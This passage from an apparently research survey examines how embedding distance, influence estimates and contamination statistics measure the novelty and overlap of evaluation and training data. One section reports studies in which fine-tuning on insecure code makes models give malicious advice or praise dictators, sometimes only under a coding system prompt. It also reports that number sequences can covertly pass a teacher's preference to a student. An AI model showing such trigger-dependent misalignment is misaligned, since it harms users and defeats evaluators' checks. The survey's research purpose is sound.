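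Both measures emphasize topic because the embedder does. Suppose there are two sets of 100 prompts for testing an AI agent. The first tests a single failure, sending private data to the wrong person, in 100 different workplaces. The second tests ten failures with ten prompts each, all set in the same bank. Suppose also that, as in the earlier example of an embedding with separate blocks for content and topic, the kind of failure accounts for a tenth of the similarity and the setting for the rest.

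| Set | Average similarity in failure | Average similarity in setting | Average cosine | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure, 100 workplaces | 1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Ten failures, one bank | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The first set scores more than three times as high for diversity, although it covers one failure and the second covers ten. An evaluator who selected prompts to maximise D would tend to collect new settings.

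Real datasets can be varied in one respect and concentrated in another. The pool from which Zheng and colleagues drew their training examples has 10,815 records and covers 5,078 different tools. But of the eight sources of risk in the pool, one accounts for 62.9% of the records: malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. A diversity score based on tool descriptions would mostly reflect the variety of tools.

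Uneven coverage in a test set can also hide failures. Of the 144 HarmBench prompts that Preeti and colleagues held out, 44 concern copyright, six concern harassment, and one is in a category called "harmful". A model that refused everything except the harassment and "harmful" prompts would still have a refusal rate of 95%. Preeti and colleagues report the rate for each category, which is more informative than a single average, but one prompt is far too few to test a category.

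If failures are labelled by kind, an evaluator can hold out whole kinds directly. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of their guardrail on only two of the eight sources of risk and tested it on ATBench cases involving the other six. It classified 74.9% of them correctly, compared with 49.6% for the starting model and 76.8% for a version trained on all eight. The guardrail therefore learned something that carried over to other sources of risk. However, Zheng and colleagues had modelled their choice of tools and risks on ATBench, so the experiment does not hold out ATBench's general approach to building scenarios.

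It is harder to say whether varied wording in training leads to broader safety. Preeti and colleagues expanded their unsafe training prompts to 2,851 by adding prompts from other collections and about 2,000 paraphrases. The resulting eight-billion-parameter model refused all 144 held-out HarmBench prompts and all 200 unsafe XSTest prompts. A model trained on a sample of 500 prompts from the same mix of sources did almost as well, failing to refuse one XSTest prompt. A model trained on an earlier set of 456 prompts refused only 20.5% of the XSTest prompts. Preeti and colleagues conclude that variety in the paraphrases mattered more than the number of prompts.

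Their other results don't clearly support this explanation. They also trained three models, each on 800 prompts from one type of source: AdvBench, paraphrases, or a mix of HarmBench and another benchmark. All three refused every held-out HarmBench prompt, including the one trained on AdvBench without the paraphrases.

AdvBench was also the substitute in the experiment where refusals fell to 3.1% or less. The expanded corpus contains only 509 AdvBench prompts, so a set of 800 could hardly have covered many more topics than the earlier set of about 500. The size of the underlying model, or how often training repeated each prompt, may explain more of the difference. An experiment to isolate the effect of wording would have to hold both constant, along with the kinds of harm covered, and vary only the paraphrases.

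## Scoring the novelty of ideas that models produce

Some researchers measure novelty by asking a model for a research idea, a story or an experiment, embedding the result, and scoring it by its distance from earlier work. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, bases 70% of its novelty score on an idea's similarity to related papers and 30% on a language model's estimate.

Several studies directly test whether embedding distance tracks conceptual novelty, either by comparing it with human ratings of novelty or by measuring it on texts that researchers altered in known ways.

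### Three distance formulas

Let v be the embedding of a new idea and u₁, …, uₙ the embeddings of earlier ones. The common scores are the distance to the nearest earlier idea, the distance to their centroid c, and the average distance:

$$D_{\text{nearest}}=1-\max_j\cos(v,u_j)$$

$$D_{\text{centroid}}=1-\cos(v,c),\qquad c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j u_j$$

$$D_{\text{average}}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j\cos(v,u_j)$$

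The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) describes another version, which averages the straight-line distances to the five most similar earlier abstracts.

These formulas can rank the same ideas differently. Suppose a forecasting contest has five earlier entries. Two use decision trees and have the embedding (1, 0, 0), two use neural networks and have (0, 1, 0), and one uses a physical simulation and has (0, 0, 1). One new entry combines trees and networks and has the embedding (0.71, 0.71, 0). Another new entry copies the simulation.

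| New entry | Nearest | Centroid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees and networks combined | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Copy of the simulation | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Only the nearest distance identifies the copy. The other two formulas give it the higher novelty score because few contestants had tried a simulation.

### Agreement with human ratings

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared all three formulas with human ratings. AI agents worked on contests from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, and could make up to ten complete attempts per run. Three annotators rated 300 attempts from 0 (a repeat of an earlier approach) to 4 (a new framing of the problem), comparing each attempt only with earlier ones in the same run.

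| Score | Rank correlation with human labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.73 |
| Nearest distance | 0.64 |
| Centroid distance | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.54 |
| Share of concepts not used before | 0.51 |
| Average distance | 0.50 |

The order of the three distances fits the forecasting example, because the centroid and average distances can be large for an attempt that repeats a rarely used approach.

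The comparison also favours embeddings. Every attempt in a run addresses the same contest, so differences in topic, which dominate many similarity scores, hardly arise.

To measure novelty relative to human work, Bhushan and colleagues searched 877 to 3,747 public solutions per contest for those most similar to the agent's, then had GPT-5 rate the novelty of the agent's approach against them. Agents running on GPT-5 averaged 1.42 on the 0–4 scale, compared with 0.74 for gold-medal human solutions, but only 21% of the agents' runs reached medal level. As a check, the researchers also scored solutions written for a different contest, which had the highest average, 2.39. They take the gap between this and the agents' average as evidence that the agents' novelty was not aimless, but the result also shows that a solution can score high on novelty without addressing the problem.

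Agreement with human ratings is weaker for research ideas in general. *Navigating Ideation Space* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained separate embeddings for a paper's problem, method and findings. Its novelty score correlated at 0.37 with expert ratings of 93 ideas, which accounts for about 14% of the variation in those ratings.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, which collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. The scientists judged ideas that models had generated from the background and research question of the scientists' own papers. On 5,000 pairs of ideas, embedding distance was about as accurate as chance at predicting which idea was rated more novel.

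That result covers only the distance from each idea to the background and question in the prompt, not to earlier research. When Bao and colleagues instead compared the ideas with a relevant earlier one, the scientist's own hypothesis, similarity did predict novelty ratings. An increase of 0.1 in cosine similarity went with a rating about 0.3 points lower on a nine-point scale.

### A benchmark without novelty labels

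Human ratings can also be misleading. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) examined reviewers' novelty scores from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Of eight automatic systems, only RAG-Novelty produced scores that matched the reviewers' well, with a correlation of 0.69 for technical novelty. In this system, a language model rates a paper after reading its abstract and a summary of related work.

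When Liu and Zhai replaced each summary with one from another paper chosen at random, the correlation was still 0.68. It disappeared among accepted papers alone. RAG-Novelty was apparently picking out papers that reviewers liked, and reviewers' novelty scores are closely tied to overall quality.

Their benchmark therefore needs no novelty labels. It scores the same paper against two pools of other papers and checks whether the score moves in the right direction. The checks, called probes, follow from three axioms:

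- **Redundancy:** the novelty score should fall as the pool covers more of the paper's content.
- **Relevance:** the score should rise as the pool becomes less relevant to the paper.
- **Temporality:** the score should fall as the pool moves later in time.

Liu and Zhai applied the probes to 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research, with about 1,200 to 1,900 papers available per area. The table gives the percentage of papers for which a score moved correctly. Random scores would pass about 50% of the time, and a score that doesn't move counts as a failure.

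| Probe | Nearest distance | Neighbourhood density | NovaScore | AI Scientist judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 100 | 99 | 73 | 70 |
| Add a paraphrase | 99 | 97 | 49 | 73 |
| Add a quarter of the paper's claims, spread out | 66 | 53 | 43 | 50 |
| Add all of its claims to one other paper | 79 | 60 | 51 | 59 |
| Switch to a pool from a distant field | 100 | 99 | 46 | 89 |
| Remove the papers it cites | 59 | 79 | 38 | 64 |
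| Replace the newest earlier papers with later ones | 42 | 36 | 31 | 40 |

Neighbourhood density and NovaScore both use embeddings. Neighbourhood density measures how crowded the area around a paper is. NovaScore uses a language model to split a paper into claims and checks each claim against the pool. The AI Scientist judge is a language model that searches the pool and decides whether the paper is novel. Liu and Zhai tested this judge on only three of the ten areas because of the cost.

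The embedding methods detect copies and paraphrases almost perfectly, but do much worse when the overlap is spread across several papers. For the third probe, a language model reworded each paper's claims, about seven per paper. Liu and Zhai then added a quarter of them to the abstracts of similar papers, one claim to each, so no single abstract resembled the whole paper. When they added all the claims in their original wording, the nearest distance fell for 91% of papers, and by more than with reworded claims.

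The probe only requires a paper that combines known claims to score as less novel than it would if none of those claims had appeared before, so the combination itself can still count as a contribution.

Liu and Zhai found a similar result in 197 real cases where an ICLR reviewer disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. Adding the named paper to the pool lowered the nearest distance in only 25% of cases. The embeddings usually placed the named paper close to the disputed one, at a median rank of eighth. But the nearest distance changes only if the added paper ranks first, so much of the failure comes from using only the nearest distance. A judge reading the 20 nearest papers would have seen the named one in more than half of the cases.

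The passage of time also distorts novelty scores. An idea should look less novel against later work, since later papers may build on it and absorb it. But when novelty was measured by distance to the nearest paper, 75% of papers looked more novel against later papers than against the whole pool of earlier ones. Liu and Zhai suggest that the language of a field drifts over time, which increases a paper's distance from both earlier and later work.

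### Language models as judges of novelty

Using a language model to score novelty doesn't guarantee better results. NovaScore missed more than a quarter of exact copies, and the AI Scientist judge did no better than chance when claims were spread across papers. Another method ranks ideas through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Adding a paraphrase of a paper lowered the original's rank, but adding an unrelated paper lowered it about as much.

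OpenNovelty, which compares individual contributions with retrieved papers and cites its evidence, did much better. In a test on 100 papers from two areas, it identified the planted source for every exact copy, for 96% to 100% of paraphrases, and for 76% to 78% of papers whose claims were spread out. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered pools. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table because OpenNovelty had to identify the overlapping work rather than adjust a score.

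Judges can also be sensitive to their instructions. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) had judges compare pairs of research abstracts. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs. Bhushan and colleagues found far more stability when they removed parts of GPT-5's prompt one at a time, as the model's correlation with human labels never fell below 0.68.

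An important difference between the tasks is that GPT-5 could read all the agent's earlier attempts, whereas a judge of a research idea must know or find the relevant literature. However, giving the judges five related abstracts helped little in Sternlicht and colleagues' tests.

### Which changes to a story raise its score

*GENIE* (2026) tests what affects embedding distance in fiction. The researchers took 100 stories written by language models and had another model change one feature at a time, such as the plot or the setting. They also made three paraphrases of each story. They then measured each version's average cosine distance from 3,404 other model-written stories.

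Each effect size in the table is the average change in a score divided by its standard deviation. The last column is for the researchers' own method, which has a language model answer questions about each feature and compare the answers across stories.

| Change to the story | Cosine distance | GENIE |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Style | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Narrative perspective | 0.67 | 1.01 |
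| Characters | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Paraphrase only | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Social atmosphere | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Plot | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Cosine distance changed twice as much with a paraphrase as with a new plot, and three times as much with a change of style. This would be expected if embeddings mostly encode topic and style. The paper still classes cosine distance as robust to paraphrasing because the change was small enough to pass a test of statistical equivalence.

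The weak response to plot may not be a mistake, because the researchers chose each new plot without checking how common it was among the other stories, so the new plot wasn't always rarer. The response to paraphrasing is harder to defend, since a paraphrase adds no new content.

### Old ideas in new words

An idea can also pass a novelty check because its source is hard to find. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to examine 50 research documents written by language models. Thirty-six were newly generated proposals on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples that two earlier projects had published to demonstrate their systems. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to assume plagiarism and search for the source.

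The raters scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method of one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the suspected source papers to confirm ratings of 4 or 5.

| Rating | Confirmed by source authors | Including unconfirmed cases |
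|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 12 of 50 (24%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 showcased examples. One of these proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An earlier paper had described the same method, calling the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix". Expert reviewers in the original project had not noticed the match, probably because their task was to rate the idea, not to look for a source.

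Telling experts to expect plagiarism may have inflated their ratings, and source authors lowered four of those ratings by two points or more. The study also had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it doesn't show that models restate earlier work more often than people do.

To test automatic checks for copying, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers. A language model given a disguised proposal alongside its source detected the copying about 89% of the time. Finding the source was the main difficulty, since the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o when the model had to search the literature for it.

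OpenScholar, a research assistant that searches 237 million embedded passages from 45 million papers, found none of the sources for a sample of 36 proposals. Its task was very different from the one in Liu and Zhai's benchmark, where detection of paraphrases was near-perfect. In the benchmark, the paraphrase was in a pool of at most a couple of thousand papers and only had to change the score. OpenScholar had to pick the source from millions of papers, and in a related test it suggested only four or five papers per document. A list that short would have left out a source ranked eighth, which is where the typical paper named by an ICLR reviewer ranked.

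## Learning that carries over between distant texts

A paraphrase shares its content with the source, but some training texts change a model's answers to questions with which they share neither wording nor content. An evaluator wants to know how much training on one text changes the model's behaviour on another, and embedding distance is useful only to the extent that it predicts this.

### Estimating influence

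The direct test is to train a model twice, with and without a given text, and compare the results on the test item. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the difference from gradients. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test item would change if one training text counted slightly more:

$$\Delta L_{\text{test}}\approx-\varepsilon\;g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_{\text{train}}$$

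Here ε is the extra weight given to the training text, and each g is the gradient of the loss on one of the two texts. H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the total training loss, which measures how sharply that loss rises when the parameters change.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradients are (2, 1) for the test item, (1, 1) for text A and (1, −2) for text B. If the curvature is 1 for both parameters, training on A lowers the test loss by 3ε and training on B leaves it unchanged. If the curvature for the first parameter is 4 instead, that parameter contributes a quarter as much, so A lowers the loss by 1.5ε and B raises it by 1.5ε. The texts' embeddings would be the same in both cases because the texts are the same.

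Influence scores are estimates, and for large models they rest on rough approximations of H. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, add that scores based on a single test example tend to be higher for texts with similar wording and syntax, a weakness embeddings share. Experiments that train on the texts are therefore stronger evidence.

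### Facts and procedures

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared similar texts with influential ones for an eight-billion-parameter model. They used each method to choose ten texts for each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located.

They scored the choices in two ways. The rank score is 1 if the first text chosen always states the fact, and 0.5 if the fact always first appears in the second. For the other score, they trained the finished model for one extra step on each chosen text and measured the average change in the probability of the right answer.

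| Method | Rank score, Wikipedia | Change in probability, Wikipedia | Rank score, C4 | Change in probability, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko (embeddings) | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar (gradients) | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

Embeddings were good at finding statements of a fact, but training on those statements changed the model least. Even Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability of the answer by only 0.52%. TrackStar often retrieved passages that suggested the answer without stating it. For a question about a man's native language, the top-ranked passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a likely answer.

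The comparison favours TrackStar, which chooses texts by the finished model's gradients, because the extra training step follows those gradients too. It also doesn't show which texts first taught the model the fact, because a model that learned a fact early in training may gain little from training on it again. As models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar chose more texts that state the fact, which fits the earlier finding that stronger models' gradients depend less on surface form.

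Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the influence of five million pretraining documents on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical reasoning questions, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations.

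Ruis and colleagues found the answers to the factual questions in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. They found answers to the reasoning questions there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. A lack of answers in the documents doesn't fully explain this, because for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions they found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500.

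Explanations of the method, in code or in mathematical notation, ranked highly for the slope questions. At least one such explanation was among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. One of these documents was a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern.

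This is good evidence that a method can carry over where a specific answer doesn't. It is weaker evidence against embedding distance as a measure of novelty, because Ruis and colleagues didn't measure it, and a function with the comment "Calculate the slope" may not be very far from a question about slopes. They also searched only a sample of the pretraining data, so they may have missed rare documents with more influence.

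In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve ways of scoring training texts, including two recent embedders and several gradient methods, for seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Scores based on different kinds of information agreed only weakly overall, and the agreement varied a lot by task but little by model. They didn't retrain models without the top-ranked texts, so their results don't show which scores are right.

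In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) measured how close each item in a mathematics test was to its nearest training item in gradient space, then checked which items the model newly answered correctly after training. Gradient similarity predicted these items with an area under the curve of 0.684, where 0.5 is guessing, so it was informative but far from reliable.

For images, *GUDA* (2026) compares average CLIP similarity with measures of the effect of removing a whole group of training images. CLIP similarity was sometimes competitive at ranking the groups but usually worse at identifying the most important one.

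### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Fine-tuning can also change answers on subjects that the training data never mention. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples in which prompts were answered with insecure code, though the prompts hadn't asked for security flaws. The models then sometimes gave malicious advice or praised dictators when asked about subjects other than programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

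Training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned, but the effect depends on how the training data frame the code. Secure code didn't cause it, and it largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The two insecure datasets contain the same vulnerable code, so an embedder would probably place them close together and about equally far from a question about dictators, even though only the one without the course framing made the models broadly misaligned.

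The effect also varies by model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that researchers have since reproduced it with other models and other data, including bad medical advice. It also notes the criticism that training only on narrow data is unrealistic and that experiments should mix in harmless examples. Kowal and colleagues included harmless examples as half of each of their four datasets, and the models still became misaligned. Removing the examples with the highest influence scores and retraining substantially reduced the effect.

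Closeness to the training data can still affect when misaligned behaviour appears. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless behaviour. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but when the researchers added a system prompt about coding, it again gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions. A test set chosen to be far from the training data could therefore miss behaviour that a closer one would reveal.

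Researchers disagree about why training a model on insecure code changes its other behaviour. One explanation is that flawed code is evidence about the kind of author who would write it, and the model adopts that character everywhere. Another is that the parameter changes that help the model write insecure code happen to affect other behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that these accounts rest on different data, models and training methods, which makes them hard to test against one another.

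Reddy and colleagues looked for the connection in gradients. They measured how similar the gradient of each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples was to the gradients of a misaligned model's harmful answers. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model. The two kinds of code look alike, so the gradients reflect a difference that is hard to see in the text.

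But these models had already trained on insecure code, which may explain some of the difference. The measurement also came after the misalignment appeared, so it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the misalignment.

Their other experiment did test a prediction. They removed the 20% of *Tulu 3*'s fine-tuning data whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, then trained three small models on the rest. For comparison, they instead removed the 20% that an LLM judge rated least safe. The table gives the success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request.

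| Model | All data | Judge removes 20% | Gradients remove 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradient filter tended to remove simple coding tasks, arithmetic word problems and mathematics solutions in which a Python program had crashed. Reddy and colleagues stress that they haven't shown these features cause the harm. Few of the examples look unsafe, so a judge forced to remove a fifth of them must discard a lot of harmless text. The experiment didn't include an embedding filter for comparison, but it shows that training on harmless-looking text can make a model less safe.

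### Number sequences that pass on a preference

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training text has no visible connection with the behaviour the model learns from it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in four steps with open models.

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves an animal, such as wolves.
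2. Have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of these answers, without the instruction about wolves.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student, Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. When Nief and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt for both fine-tuning and testing, the share rose to as much as 50.4%.

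Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurs only when the teacher and student are built from the same base model. They explain that the teacher differs from the base model by a small change in its parameters. When a student starts from the base model's parameters and learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, its parameters move in roughly the same direction, which also affects what it says about animals.

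Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the fine-tuning method and the prompt. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights instead of the weights themselves. The size of this addition is called its rank. With Qwen's default prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 9.1% of answers at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Removing the default prompt from the test reduced the rank 32 figure from 50.4% to 12.9%, while a prompt that called the model ChatGPT in both fine-tuning and testing raised the highest figure to 97.9%.

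Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute some of these conditions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They produced the effect in Pythia-160M, a small model, while training all its weights. They also produced it between different models, though usually much more weakly. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and the median increase in the animal's probability when it did.

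| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model therefore isn't necessary for transfer, but it makes a large difference. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so transfer between different models may be weaker in practice. The disagreement about LoRA may arise because Nief and colleagues used much larger models that had already learned to follow instructions.

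Tang and colleagues also tested which feature of the numbers carries the preference. They replaced each number with a random one, drawn to match how often the teacher used each number at the start of its answers. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, so much of the signal came from which numbers the teacher favoured. In OLMo, only 5% to 36% remained. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a possible link between numbers and animals. In an earlier study, making a model more likely to write "owl" also made it more likely to write "087".

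An embedder would place numbers generated by a teacher model that favors wolves close to any other list of numbers and far from a question about animals. A better embedder wouldn't solve this, because it would still give two texts the same distance whichever student model trained on them. Training on the numbers can change a student's answers about animals a lot or hardly at all, depending on the student.

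Training on distant data can also help. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that pretraining on sequences generated by simple algorithms improves particular kinds of algorithmic reasoning.

### Choosing training data close to a benchmark

These cases show that distant texts can matter, but closeness can still be informative. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the best evidence that closeness helps. The researchers embedded the training questions of ten benchmarks and ten million web documents. They ranked the documents by similarity to each question and scored each document by its best rank for any question. They then trained a simple classifier to predict which documents would score well, applied it to the whole corpus and kept the top 10% of the text.

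A model with seven billion parameters averaged 66.5% on the ten benchmarks when trained on this selection, compared with 64.8% with a standard quality filter and 63.3% with no filter. In smaller training runs, the method needed about 35% to 55% as much computing power as existing filters to reach the same score.

The gains were also specific to the target benchmark. The next table shows accuracy after selecting data for one benchmark at a time. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short text, MMLU tests academic knowledge, and TriviaQA consists of trivia questions.

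| Data selected for | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5% | 28.7% | 15.6% |
| MMLU | 50.8% | 53.0% | 25.3% |
| TriviaQA | 50.4% | 42.2% | 48.8% |

Training data selected for its closeness to a benchmark worked best on that benchmark. The model trained on data close to HellaSwag scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions.

Copied test questions probably don't explain the gains. Selecting documents by their similarity to the training questions worked as well as selecting them by their similarity to the test questions, and removing string matches with the test changed the average by only 0.2 points. String matching would miss reworded duplicates, though.

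Even the top-ranked of the selected documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the benchmark question for which they ranked highest. A pipeline with a typical cut-off of 0.85 would report no overlap, yet choosing these documents over others raised the scores. Embedding similarity was useful here for ranking documents, even though all of them fell below the cut-off.

A large difference in scale could explain why Spiesberger and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear gain from fine-tuning on a benchmark's close neighbours. They used a small number of neighbours and a finished model, whereas here the selection determined all of the model's training text, about 1.4 trillion tokens in the largest runs. A weak average benefit can add up over that much text even if most documents contribute nothing measurable. Similarity can therefore be a good guide to which kinds of text help with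 a benchmark without reliably predicting whether a particular text will help.

The model trained for the ten benchmarks averaged 44.2% on 39 other benchmarks, lower than the 46.3% averaged by the model trained with the standard filter. A developer who looked only at those ten benchmarks would have overestimated the general improvement, even with no test questions in the training data.

### Similar questions, different results

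Evaluators sometimes use embeddings to shorten a benchmark, assuming that a model will do about equally well on similar questions. Zhong, Yi and Ye (2025) tested this assumption in *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering*. They grouped a benchmark's questions into clusters, tested a model only on the question nearest the centre of each cluster, and assumed that it would get the same result on the rest of that cluster. For example, if a model gets the central question right in a cluster of 60 questions and wrong in a cluster of 40, its estimated score is 60%.

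They grouped the questions in two ways. One used sentence embeddings, and the other used earlier models' results, putting questions together if the same models tended to get them right.

| Questions grouped by | Average error in score | Average error in ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings | 0.210 | 6.7 places |
| Earlier models' results | 0.035 | 2.9 places |

With embeddings, the estimated score was off by 21 percentage points on average. Zhong and colleagues suggest that past results reflect how difficult a question is, while its embedding does not. "What is 6 × 7?" and "What is 6,847 × 7,193?" are similar as texts, but a small model may answer only the first correctly.

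The experiment was small and used a single older embedder, so the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere. It also compared test questions with one another, not with training data. But it suggests that novelty checks may have the same problem. A model that has trained on a question's nearest neighbour may still fail the question because it is harder, not because the neighbour was irrelevant.

### False alarms and misses

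Embedding distance can therefore mislead an evaluator in two ways. The first is a false alarm, where a training item is close to the test item but training on it doesn't help a model solve the test item, as with the "subsequence" version of the MBPP exercise. An evaluator who trusts the distance will discard a valid test question or report contamination that isn't there. The evaluator can usually catch the mistake by reading the two texts.

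A miss is a training item that is far from the test item but changes the model's answer to it. A careful reader can spot some misses. Anyone who knows Kadane's algorithm can see that the subarray exercise gives away the solution to the MBPP exercise, if a search brings the two together. But no reader would connect a list of three-digit numbers with a question about wolves, or see from a code sample alone that it could lead a model to praise dictators. An evaluator has to examine the model as well as the texts to find misses of this kind.

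## Other ways to decide what is new

An evaluator can also decide what is new by checking whether exposure changes a model's scores, writing questions that the model can't have trained on, or judging directly whether two items are equivalent. These methods need different kinds of access, and none detects every kind of overlap.

### Comparing flagged questions with the rest

If an overlap metric works, a model should do unusually well on the questions the metric flags. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, turned this idea into a method called ConTAM. It needs the training data, the model's result on each question, and a metric that scores each question's overlap with the data. ConTAM flags the questions whose overlap is above a cut-off and calculates the estimated performance gain, which is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score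 on the unflagged questions.

Suppose a metric flags 400 of 1,000 questions, and a model gets 80% of those right and 60% of the rest. Its overall score is 68%, which is 8 points above its score on the unflagged questions, so the estimated gain is 8 points. Singh and colleagues divide this gain by its standard error at each cut-off for flagging and choose the cut-off with the highest result. Once the overlap scores have been computed, this takes almost no extra computation.

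One study compared four string-matching metrics on 13 benchmarks and seven Llama 1 and Pythia models. The best metric counted only the longest match between a question and the training data. Using it, the study found a significant gain from overlap with the training data for 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 using the others. For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Searching for matches longer than eight tokens, as several laboratories do, missed many questions on which the models seemed to benefit.

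The estimated gain is only a correlation. Questions about famous facts share more text with the web and are also easier, so a model with no exposure might score 80% on the flagged questions too. ConTAM also fails when nearly every question is contaminated. Every MBPP task has a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data, so a perfect metric would leave no clean tasks for comparison.

Singh and colleagues tried embeddings only in a small pilot, which missed too many matches. Spiesberger and colleagues later ran published decontamination methods on the duplicates they had confirmed. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs or 0.3% of the MBPP pairs, and a code embedder with a cut-off of 0.8 removed 0.2% of the MBPP pairs. These figures are low partly because Olmo's developers had already filtered out string matches. In ConTAM, missed duplicates end up in the "clean"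 group and raise its score, which makes the estimated gain too small.

### Comparing a benchmark with a reference test

Outsiders can't use ConTAM on most models. As Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, most developers publish no figures on the overlap between training and test data, and nobody else can measure it without the training data. *ConStat* needs only the model's answers. It compares the model's scores on a benchmark and on a reference test, which can be a reworded version of the benchmark, a set of newly generated questions or another benchmark of the same ability.

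The two tests may differ in difficulty, so *ConStat* first runs about 20 other models on both and fits a curve H that converts a reference score into an expected benchmark score. The estimated inflation is then

$$\delta=S_{\text{benchmark}}-H(S_{\text{reference}})$$

In one illustration, a model that scores 60% on the reference test is expected to score 37% on the benchmark. It actually scores 72%, so the inflation is 35 points. Repeating the calculation on resampled questions and models shows how likely such a gap is to arise by chance.

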